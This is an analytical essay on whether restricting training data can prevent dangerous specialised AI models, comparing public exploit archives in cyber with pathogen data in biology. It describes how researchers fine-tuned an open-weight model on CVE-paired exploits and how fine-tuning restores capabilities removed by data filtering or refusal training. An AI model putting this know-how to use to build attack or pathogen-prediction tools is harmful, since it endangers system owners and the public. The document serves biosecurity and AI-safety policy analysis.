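# Public exploit data and why cyber differs from biology

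## Vulnerabilities, exploits and specialised models

Offensive security is the practice of breaking into computer systems, either to attack them or to test them on their owners' behalf. It depends on vulnerabilities, flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the owner did not permit, and on exploits, code that takes advantage of those flaws. People in the field publish a great deal about both, so anyone can read descriptions of known vulnerabilities and download sample exploits and complete attack tools.

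Some biosecurity researchers want the opposite policy for the most dangerous data in their field. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue that an AI model's capabilities depend closely on its training data. They add that computing power and coding skill are now easy to obtain, so controls on data may be among the most effective ways left to keep dangerous biological models from spreading. The data-scarcity argument is that society can prevent a dangerous specialised model because its training data is scarce and can be kept scarce.

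Hazardous training data may be the binding limit for specialised models in biology, meaning the constraint that sets how far a capability goes, so that relaxing any other changes little. In cyber, such data is published. Either dangerous specialised models should be easy to build there, or the binding limit is something other than data. To tell which, we need to know what exploit data consists of, which is easiest to see by following a single vulnerability from discovery onwards.

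### The life of a vulnerability

React is a widely used free library for building web applications. In November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson found a flaw in the part of React that runs on web servers. The software mishandled some of the data it received, so an attacker could run programs on a server without logging in, by sending it a specially made request. Security specialists call this remote code execution. The flaw soon became known as React2Shell.

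According to the timeline in React (2025), Davidson reported the flaw privately on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's staff confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the developers had a fix and were checking it with hosting companies, some of which had protections running before the flaw was public. On 3 December React released the fix and disclosed the vulnerability.

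This order, with the private report first and the public details after the fix, is the norm and is called coordinated disclosure. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the finder usually gives the software's maintainer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix the flaw. Four days was unusually quick. In their sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

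React2Shell was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix yet, until 3 December. It then became an N-day, a vulnerability whose fix is public.

The announcement came with a CVE record, CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that gives each known vulnerability one public entry and a unique number. An authorised organisation often reserves the number when it receives a private report and publishes the entry later. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) puts the average wait between reservation and publication at about 33 days in 2024, down from more than 400 in 2013. React2Shell briefly had a second number for Next.js, a web framework that includes its own copy of React, but the CVE programme rejected it as a duplicate. React rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score on the standard severity scale.

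A CVE record states that a flaw exists and roughly what it allows, but not how to trigger it. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that demonstrates how to trigger the flaw, though it is often not reliable enough for a real attack. Within hours of the announcement of React2Shell, people were sharing supposed proofs of concept for it, many of them worthless. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that these samples worked only against sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors, which the real flaw did not require. Some had already appeared in publications and vulnerability databases. A genuine proof of concept began circulating about 30 hours after disclosure, and Davidson, who had held back to give people time to update, released more several hours later. Anyone who had collected training data in the first day would have collected mostly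 fakes.

A working exploit reliably gives an attacker a useful result on a real target. One appeared almost immediately for React2Shell. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that the security company had confirmed a working, attack-ready exploit in public circulation by the afternoon of 4 December.

The step can be much longer. In October 2026 a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, caused similar alarm under the name PHP2Shell. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation about a week in. A laboratory in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which he had deliberately configured to favour the attacker. The security firm Trail of Bits had an exploit that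 its chief executive called production-grade and effective against ordinary server configurations. The firm had not released it, so the best exploit in this case was unavailable to anyone hoping to train a model on public exploits. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs warned against confusing three things: a large number of attempts, an exploit that works on one particular server, and an exploit that succeeds across many configurations.

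Once a reliable exploit is public, somebody usually packages it. Rapid7 and a community of volunteers develop Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for penetration testing, which means attacking systems with the owner's permission. Its modules let users run exploits without understanding the underlying flaws, and it had one for React2Shell by 5 December, two days after the fix. The same morning, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the vulnerability to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. By 8 December, Rapid7 had seen attacks on its decoy servers that copied the technique of the first genuine public exploit and swapped in malicious programs. This is fairly direct evidence that attackers reuse what researchers publish.

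Attackers do not always wait for a public exploit. CyberScoop's *React2Shell fallout spreads to sensitive targets as public exploits hit all-time high* reports that Amazon saw two hacking groups try to exploit the React2Shell vulnerability within hours of its disclosure. No genuine exploit was public at that point, so the groups were either using code that did not work or had their own exploit, perhaps built from the fix.

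React2Shell is an extreme case. Two weeks after its disclosure, the research company VulnCheck had confirmed nearly 200 valid public exploits for it, the most for any CVE. The speed at which exploits appeared was less unusual. Lbath and colleagues found that the median gap between a CVE record and the first public exploit code was one to two days from 2020 to 2025, and five days in 2026.

The last stage, when the people who run the software install the fix, is the slowest. The fix protects nobody until then, and the time between its becoming public and its reaching users is called the patch gap. CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims* reported that half of the exposed vulnerable systems still lacked React's fix about a week after its release. Almost a year later, Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via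 React2Shell Exploitation*, described a new campaign against the same flaw. The thieves took more than 50,000 passwords and access keys. Arghire reports that these came from over 400 organisations, while CloudSEK's *React2Keys* counts more than 19,000 victims. Large organisations are slow to install even routine updates. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch for software on employees' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of those machines.

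*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes an earlier framework that names nine dates in a vulnerability's life, from the day a programmer introduces the flaw to the day an organisation installs the fix. According to that earlier work, vendors seldom publish these dates. Without them, it is hard to say how often attackers strike before a fix exists. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of attacks in 2025, and finds that attackers had used about 29% of known exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day the CVE record appeared. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that not all of these were zero-days, because in some cases a public advisory came before the attacks and the CVE record came after them.

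Most exploited flaws are N-days. The security company Flashpoint says they make up more than 80% of the exploited flaws on its list. This is because they take attackers far less time, effort and money to research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. Public exploit data also consists overwhelmingly of N-days, because flaws generally enter the archives only after their finders disclose them. A model that learned only to reproduce such data would still be useful to attackers for as long as patch gaps stay wide.

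### How a specialist is made

A narrow specialist is a model, usually small, that has had further training for one domain. A frontier generalist, by contrast, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers usually build a specialist from an open-weight model that can already read English and write code. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public.

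One way to specialise a model is to fine-tune it on examples. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, using examples that covered more than 4,500 CVEs. Each example paired a description of a vulnerability with a proof-of-concept exploit from ExploitDB, a public archive. Many of the raw exploits were incomplete or cluttered with irrelevant material, so the researchers had a stronger model rewrite them and write out the reasoning that leads to each one.

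The training itself is simple to state. Write *x* for the description, *y* for the reasoning and exploit that should follow it, and *θ* for the model's parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts *θ* to make this quantity, summed over all the examples, as small as possible:

L(*θ*) = − Σ log p(*y* | *x*; *θ*)

The term p(*y* | *x*; *θ*) is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer given the description, so lowering L makes the reference answers more likely. Chen and colleagues left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, so the training fit on a single rented machine with eight graphics processors. The procedure never runs the exploit. It trains the model to produce text that resembles the reference answers, including any errors they contain.

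Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks requires no worked answers, only tasks and a reliable way to check success. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Several kinds of hacking task can be checked this way. A capture-the-flag task is a practice puzzle that ends in the recovery of a hidden string, so the program only has to compare two strings. CyberGym, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss, runs a proof of concept against the software before and after the fix, and counts the attempt as a success if it crashes the old version but not the new one. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for attacks with many steps, in which a program can record how far the intruder got. Researchers built many of these checks to grade models, but developers can use the same kind of check to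 train them.

A specialised model still takes in text and returns text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A harness typically runs the model's commands, feeds back the output, keeps notes when the record grows too long, and starts again after a failure. More elaborate harnesses divide the work. Among the systems that Chen and colleagues survey, one analyses the target program and plans the attack before writing any code, and another splits a task among several agents.

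Repeated tries can make a model much more likely to succeed at a task. If its chance of success is *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per try, fifty tries give about 92%. Real tries are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the gain is only useful if something can recognise the try that worked. A reported success rate depends on the harness and the number of tries allowed as well as the model, so two rates are comparable only if the harness and number of tries match.

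### Two kinds of biological model

Biosecurity researchers worry about two sorts of AI. The first is language models, either general-purpose or specialised versions of them, which are trained on text and can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed. The second is models trained on biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent proteins or genomes. These models predict what a sequence will do or design a new one. Examples are ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which models genomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models, which do not converse, have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model, including controls on its training data.

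The data-scarcity argument is strongest for sequence models, because their abilities depend on specific bodies of data. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 weakened them on certain viral tasks by leaving out viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues most want to guard functional data, meaning measurements of what a biological sequence does, which require laboratory experiments. A language model learns biology from papers, textbooks and many other sources that repeat much of the same information, so it is harder to identify which data to restrict.

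Most specialised cyber models are language models, so Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen is more like a chatbot that gives biological advice than a sequence model such as Evo 2. Evidence about what a language model gains from exploit data therefore needs care when applied to sequence models. The comparison with a chatbot is also imperfect, because an exploit is itself text. Someone who gets a laboratory protocol from a chatbot still needs equipment and skill that the chatbot cannot supply, whereas an exploit written by a language model is a finished product that the model's harness can run immediately.

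## The data-scarcity argument in biology

The data-scarcity argument depends on four conditions:

1. Dependence: a model cannot gain the dangerous capability without a particular kind of training data.
2. Scarcity: little of that data exists, or few people have it.
3. Costly substitutes: making equivalent data, or reaching the same capability without it, is expensive.
4. Control: the people who hold the data can decide who gets it and can keep it from leaking.

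All four conditions have to hold, because withholding data achieves little if models can do without it, or if attackers can download it, make their own or steal it. They also have to hold for the same data. Scarcity of one kind of data does not help if models depend on another kind that is widely available. In biology, researchers have tested fairly directly whether models depend on the data, while the case for the other three conditions rests more on judgement about how laboratories produce and share data. Later sections test the evidence from cyber against all four.

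### Training without viral data

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 supplied some of the first evidence when they left viruses out of their training data as a precaution. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers' accounts of what they removed. For ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3, the developers removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. The Evo 2 team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

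Bloomfield and colleagues report that, as a result, ESM3 scored noticeably lower on virus-related benchmarks, and Evo 2 was poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses, meaning how well different variants function. The rest of Evo 2's training data did not make up for the gap, although *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) puts it at about nine trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, from all domains of life.

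In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations on the proteins of human viruses. They compared the model's ranking of the mutations with the rankings measured in 16 laboratory datasets. The average strength of the rank correlation was 0.034, on a scale where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly, so Evo 2 was almost useless for predicting the effects of these mutations.

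*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, an older family of protein models. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins at filling in hidden parts of a sequence, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. They largely kept their performance on other proteins. The losses were concentrated among viruses that infect humans. They also grew with model size over the range studied, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, so larger models were no better at working out the missing biology from everything else they had learned.

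Language models are a harder test of dependence because so many texts repeat the same biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model saw all the data. For the others, the researchers first flagged every document containing at least two terms typical of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

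The strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised material. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a small classifier that judged their content, and deleted only 4.96% of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, so computation is not much of an obstacle to filtering.

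O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of non-hazardous knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can get 46% of the questions right by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of general knowledge.

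This is good evidence that a fairly small language model will not pick up specialised biology from the rest of its training data. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capability, since the benchmark tests recall of facts rather than the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. The models were also much less capable than the best of their time. Some leading developers have adopted similar filters, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but O'Brien and colleagues complain that none has given precise details of what it removed or how well this worked.

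### Putting the data back

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on the data its developers left out. Black and colleagues tried this with the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They collected 122 public genomes of viruses that infect humans, fine-tuned the model on 110 of them and held back 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2's developers had not excluded bacteriophages, so the control measures how much improvement comes from extra training on viruses in general.

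Their main measure was perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts each letter of a sequence from the letters before it. For a sequence of *N* letters,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses evenly among them gets 4. The medians were:

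| Version of Evo 2 | 110 viruses used for fine-tuning | 12 held-out viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model was barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped greatly on the genomes in the new training data, but some of that gain is presumably memorisation. The gain on the held-out viruses was small and did not differ statistically significantly from the control.

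Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. The virus was absent from both the original training data and the fine-tuning set. They scored each model by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for this task scored 0.8.

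Fine-tuning therefore restored only a little predictive ability. The experiment may understate how much fine-tuning can restore, because the researchers had too little computing power and had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which seems to have damaged the model slightly. They also tested only prediction, not whether the model could generate working sequences.

Wei and colleagues got a larger effect with a broader set of viral sequences. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's average correlation with the laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but approaches the score of an ESM-2 model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. What the model learned carried over readily between species in the same genus (a group of closely related species) but poorly between genera. This supports the dependence condition, since the model needed data from close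 relatives of the virus. It also means removing one species from a dataset does little good if its relatives remain.

In the most recent study, Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning on sequences from the removed viral families restored the performance their ESM-2 models had lost, which is the most discouraging result yet for developers who rely on filtering. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time. The UK government's AI Security Institute summed up the study in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calling such filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

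Filtered language models have resisted fine-tuning much better. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over some 10,000 training steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards added after the main training, such as teaching a model to refuse, usually fail within several hundred steps.

The amount of missing data may explain part of the difference. If the deleted documents were of average length, the strong filter removed roughly 40 billion tokens in the main phase, more than a hundred times as many as the fine-tuning restored. Someone who wants to restore a protein model can train it directly on the missing viral families.

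Filtering also did not stop the language models from using information supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be nearly as well informed as an unfiltered one. The researchers reply that the model adds little in such cases because the person could have used the search tool directly. That reply is less convincing if the model can combine many documents and reason about them better than its user can.

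Together, the filtering and fine-tuning results strengthen the case that performance depends on the data, because it fell when the data was removed and rose when the data was restored. The fine-tuning experiments also weaken the case for leaving safety to each model's developer. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, concludes in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it when the data is public and the model is open. A more durable barrier would require controlling the data itself.

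### Which biological data is scarce

Viral sequences are plentiful. For one of their tests, Wei and colleagues downloaded more than ten million distinct sequences of human-infecting viruses from a single public repository. Functional data is much scarcer. Their collection of measured mutation effects had about 156,000 entries, and their collection of virulence measurements, which record how deadly a virus is, had 369. The researchers selected data for consistency, so these numbers don't cover everything available, but the gap is very large.

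The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine similarly found a lack of high-quality data linking a pathogen's genetic sequence to traits such as virulence or transmissibility, according to *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, an article from Rosetta Commons, a network of protein-modelling laboratories. The academies also pointed to the difficulty of laboratory work, which would remain a barrier even if the data existed.

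*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) explains why biological data is hard to replace. AI systems learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without additional data because the rules are fully known, so a program can play against itself and see who wins. Nobody knows the rules of most biology in comparable detail. A model can propose a sequence, but someone generally has to do an experiment to find out what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite the cost of biological data and the expertise it requires as a reason to expect controls on it to work.

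Jaime Yassif, writing in 2026 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet. Institutions can therefore decide how to share it before anyone has a copy. They need not try to remove infectious disease data from the internet, which Yassif considers probably futile, and harmful to research and public health. If this forecast is right, the large stock of public sequences matters less than it seems to, but Yassif does not estimate how much more capable the new data would make a model.

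### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for controlling this future data. It follows an appeal from more than 100 researchers after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. The proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to what a model could learn from it. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

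| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the levels below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
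| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how they spread and cause disease | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

BDL-1 consists of sequences and protein structures. From BDL-2 upwards, the examples are mostly functional data, such as laboratory tests or sequences with notes on what they do. The authors put functional data higher because cells and organisms are complicated and noisy, which they think makes it hard to predict from a virus's genome alone how it will spread or how severe a disease it will cause. Experiments link genomes to these traits, so a model should learn more about dangerous traits from a dataset of experimental results than from the same number of bare sequences.

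Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to work with data at the two highest levels in trusted research environments, where researchers send their code to the data and only outputs that pass a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. A version for pathogen data would also have to prevent users from taking away models trained on the most hazardous material, since a model can retain much of the information in its training data.

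Few secure computing systems have handled large-scale AI training. The National Academies describe All of Us, a US health research programme that lets scientists build models inside its computing environment but not take them out. They consider this a limitation for AI development, but accept that it shows an institution can keep the whole process inside its own systems if it has to. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that secure computing on this scale would be expensive, and ask Congress to pay for a shared platform.

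They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data, and oversight committees would review the decisions by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would apply to newly created data and cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, co-author Jassi Pannu said the aim is to give legitimate researchers access without anyone posting such data where people can download it anonymously.

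### Objections to the biological case

Some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this themselves, and it is relevant to both dependence and substitutes. If enough sequences can stand in for laboratory measurements, restricting access to the measurements achieves little. The specialist tool that scored 0.8 in Black and colleagues' test, for example, works from sequences together with predicted structural and biophysical properties. Bloomfield and colleagues reply mainly that biological complexity limits how far sequences can replace measurements. Predicting how mutations change one protein is a narrower problem than predicting how an entire virus will spread through a population, so success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. They accept that they would have to revise the framework if models trained on large amounts of sequence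 data generalised well enough.

They also call their taxonomy a "set of hypotheses" and ask for experiments that measure what each type of data adds to a model. The ESM3, Evo 2 and ESM-2 experiments all removed or restored sequences, which belong in BDL-1, the lowest restricted level. There is good evidence that capabilities depend on sequences, but sequences are abundant and public. Functional data is scarce and most of it has yet to be produced, but it is an assumption that dangerous capabilities depend on it. The argument is plausible for functional data, but no experiment described here has shown that all four conditions hold for it.

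Critics can also say that controls come too late, since so much data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues and Yassif largely agree about existing data, so they focus on new data. Their proposals would leave today's risks roughly unchanged and try to limit the growth of future ones. For this to help much, new functional data would have to add substantially to what models can already learn from public sequences.

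The National Academies see no feasible way to identify in advance the data points that enable harmful predictions but not beneficial ones, because it is difficult to trace a neural network's prediction back to particular training data. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data to prevent harmful predictions, which the academies consider impractical and likely to hinder research. They recommend that the US government treat biological data as a strategic asset and fund more high-quality public datasets for AI.

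Maiwald and colleagues' later results partly address this objection, since filtering out viral proteins left performance on other proteins largely intact. But excluding all viral proteins is a broad measure, and vaccine designers need models that work well on viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting access to the data instead of deleting it, so that approved scientists can still train on it. That makes mistakes about which data to restrict less harmful, but it does not determine which data those should be. Yassif leaves open whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or reach further.

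Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises this concern about the version of the proposal published in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues. They would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This would help once officials recognise an outbreak as significant, but less in the first days, when scientists most need to compare data and may not yet know what they are dealing with. Rosetta Commons reports a related worry that badly designed safeguards would most burden researchers with few resources, who depend on open tools to study disease.

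Bloomfield and colleagues accept that, in the long run, their framework will work only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They are optimistic about this because no country gains from the spread of such capabilities, and because countries have cooperated on large data-sharing projects such as the Human Genome Project. But that project was meant to publish data, and countries may find it harder to agree to withhold it.

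## What exploit data is public and what it lacks

Whether the scarcity condition holds in cyber depends on which data a model needs. Anyone can download hundreds of thousands of vulnerability descriptions and tens of thousands of sample exploits. Reliable attack code for up-to-date systems rarely becomes public, and detailed records of real intrusions almost never do.

### The public archives

The public data sits in overlapping archives, which different organisations built for different purposes:

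| Archive | Maintainer | Approximate size | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | MITRE, a US non-profit, with government funding | 337,000 in March 2026 | Free to copy with attribution |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | NIST, the US standards institute | The same records, some with added detail | US public domain |
| GitHub advisories | GitHub and volunteers | Over 20,000 reviewed by 2025 | CC-BY 4.0, which requires credit |
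| Vendor advisories | Each software company | No overall count | Usually the company's copyright |
| Source-code fixes | Each open-source project | Over 31,000 in one 2024 collection | Each project's own licence |
| Proof-of-concept code on GitHub | Thousands of individuals | 47,000 repositories for flaws from 2017 to 2021 | Varies, often unstated |
| Exploit-DB | OffSec, a security training company | About 46,000 exploits | GPL-2, which requires derived software to stay open |
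| Metasploit | Rapid7 and volunteers | About 4,000 exploits in late 2024 | BSD, which allows almost any use |
| Nuclei scanner templates | ProjectDiscovery and volunteers | Over 10,000 by 2025 | MIT, which allows almost any use |
| Capture-the-flag write-ups | Individuals; the site CTFtime keeps an index | Tens of thousands | Usually unstated |
| MITRE ATT&CK | MITRE | About 200 techniques and 450 sub-techniques | Free with attribution |

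A CVE record holds little more than a number, a short description, the affected products and some links. Chen and colleagues, who give the March 2026 count, report about 248 new records a day. The NVD copies every record, and its analysts label some with a severity score, a machine-readable list of affected versions, and a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of programming error.

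Advisories tell users which versions are vulnerable and what to do about it. For open-source software, the fix is also public and shows which lines of code were wrong. *MoreFixes* (Akhoundali et al., 2024) matches more than 26,000 CVE records to fixes in nearly 7,000 projects. Companies that sell closed-source software usually release fixes only as compiled programs, so outsiders have to work out what changed.

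Exploit code varies in quality between archives. Anyone can post a supposed proof of concept on GitHub, but OffSec's *Exploit Database* (Exploit-DB) is curated. The company runs it as a non-profit service for penetration testers and researchers. It collects vulnerable software as well as exploits, which helps users test whether an exploit works. According to OffSec's *Exploit Database 2022 Update*, the downloadable copy now includes CVE numbers, so a simple program can pair each exploit with its CVE description.

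Metasploit's modules follow a common format, and its developers review them before release. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026) reports that one release in August 2026 added 16. Some of them only read files or scan for vulnerable systems, including those that run industrial plants, and don't take control of a computer.

Scanner templates are narrower still. Each describes a request to send to a server and the response that would show the server is vulnerable. Capture-the-flag write-ups cover practice puzzles rather than real targets, but they are the only archive in which people routinely explain how they worked out a solution. ATT&CK catalogues what intruders do, including steps they take after getting in, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. MITRE compiles it largely from published accounts of attacks.

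These archives are becoming easier to join. In February 2026, volunteers added ATT&CK labels to many existing Metasploit modules and enabled modules to cite GitHub advisories, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 02/13/2026* (2026).

None of the licences stops anyone from downloading the data. They may matter to a company that wants to sell a model trained on it, particularly where the terms are unstated, but they are unlikely to deter a criminal.

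### Heartbleed in the archives

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL's "heartbeat" feature let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The software did not check that the message was as long as the sender stated. A sender who overstated the length received up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers released a fix on 7 April 2014.

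Most of the archives have something on it:

| Archive | What it holds on Heartbleed |
|---|---|
| CVE record | The number CVE-2014-0160; one sentence naming the affected versions, the heartbeat feature, the effect and the two source files involved; links to other pages |
| NVD | A severity score of 7.5 out of 10; the weakness label CWE-125, "out-of-bounds read"; a list of affected products |
| OpenSSL's advisory | The cause (a missing length check); the amount of memory exposed; affected versions; credit to Neel Mehta of Google; advice to update or to rebuild the software without the feature |
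| Source-code fix | The lines before and after the change; its authors, date and explanation |
| Exploit-DB | Several exploits, the first dated 8 April 2014, each with a title, author, date, platform, CVE number and code |
| Metasploit | A module with a description, authors, references, disclosure date, settings and code |
| Scanners | A script for Nmap, a free network scanner, that reports whether a server is vulnerable |
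| Write-ups | Step-by-step accounts of Valentine, a practice machine from the training company Hack The Box that contains the flaw |
| ATT&CK | No entry for the flaw, only the general technique of exploiting software that faces the internet |

Together these cover nearly everything a person would need to understand the flaw and test a server for it, but no single archive does. The CVE record describes the effect without the method, the fix shows the mistake but not how to reach it from outside, and much of the exploit code comes with little explanation of why it works. Chen and colleagues found that information about one vulnerability is often spread over several sites with no common format. A program can use the CVE number to put the pieces together.

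The archives hold very little about what attackers did with Heartbleed. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2022, which confirms that attacks took place but does not describe them. In April 2014 the Canada Revenue Agency announced that someone had used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers. A model trained on the archives would not learn what that intruder tried first, how they picked useful data out of the leaked memory, or how the agency noticed.

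Heartbleed is one of the best-documented vulnerabilities. For most others, the only public data is a CVE record, an advisory and perhaps a fix.

### How much of the data is usable

A published report has limited use if nobody can reproduce the flaw from it. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, had security analysts spend about 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory errors in Linux software. With reports from a single website, the analysts succeeded between 4.5% and 43.8% of the time, depending on the website. Combining all the public information they could find raised the figure to about 55%. The reports often left out details such as how to install or configure the vulnerable software.

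The analysts eventually reproduced about 96% of the flaws, but only through manual debugging and informed guesses about what was missing. This suggests that most of the reports described real flaws but left out details that an expert could reconstruct with enough time. The study is from 2018 and covers one family of errors, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's reports.

Labels are another weak point. For *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, Mosievskiy (2026) collected 336,777 NVD entries and removed duplicates and entries with inadequate descriptions. That left 318,979 entries, of which 74,113 (23%) had no weakness label. Mosievskiy then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose Anthropic model, independently label all 318,979 entries. Where the NVD already had a label, the two matched exactly 73.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 84.5% when pairs in which one label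 was a more specific version of the other also counted as matches.

To see which label was wrong when the two disagreed, Mosievskiy reviewed 100 disagreements by hand and judged the model's label clearly better in 72 and the NVD's clearly better in 3. If these judgments are right, nearly a fifth of the NVD's labels would be wrong or needlessly vague. But Mosievskiy was the only reviewer, had seen the model's reasoning, and does not claim expertise in the classification system.

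Relabelling the whole collection cost about $395 in computing, so missing or vague labels would hardly stop anyone who wants to train a model.

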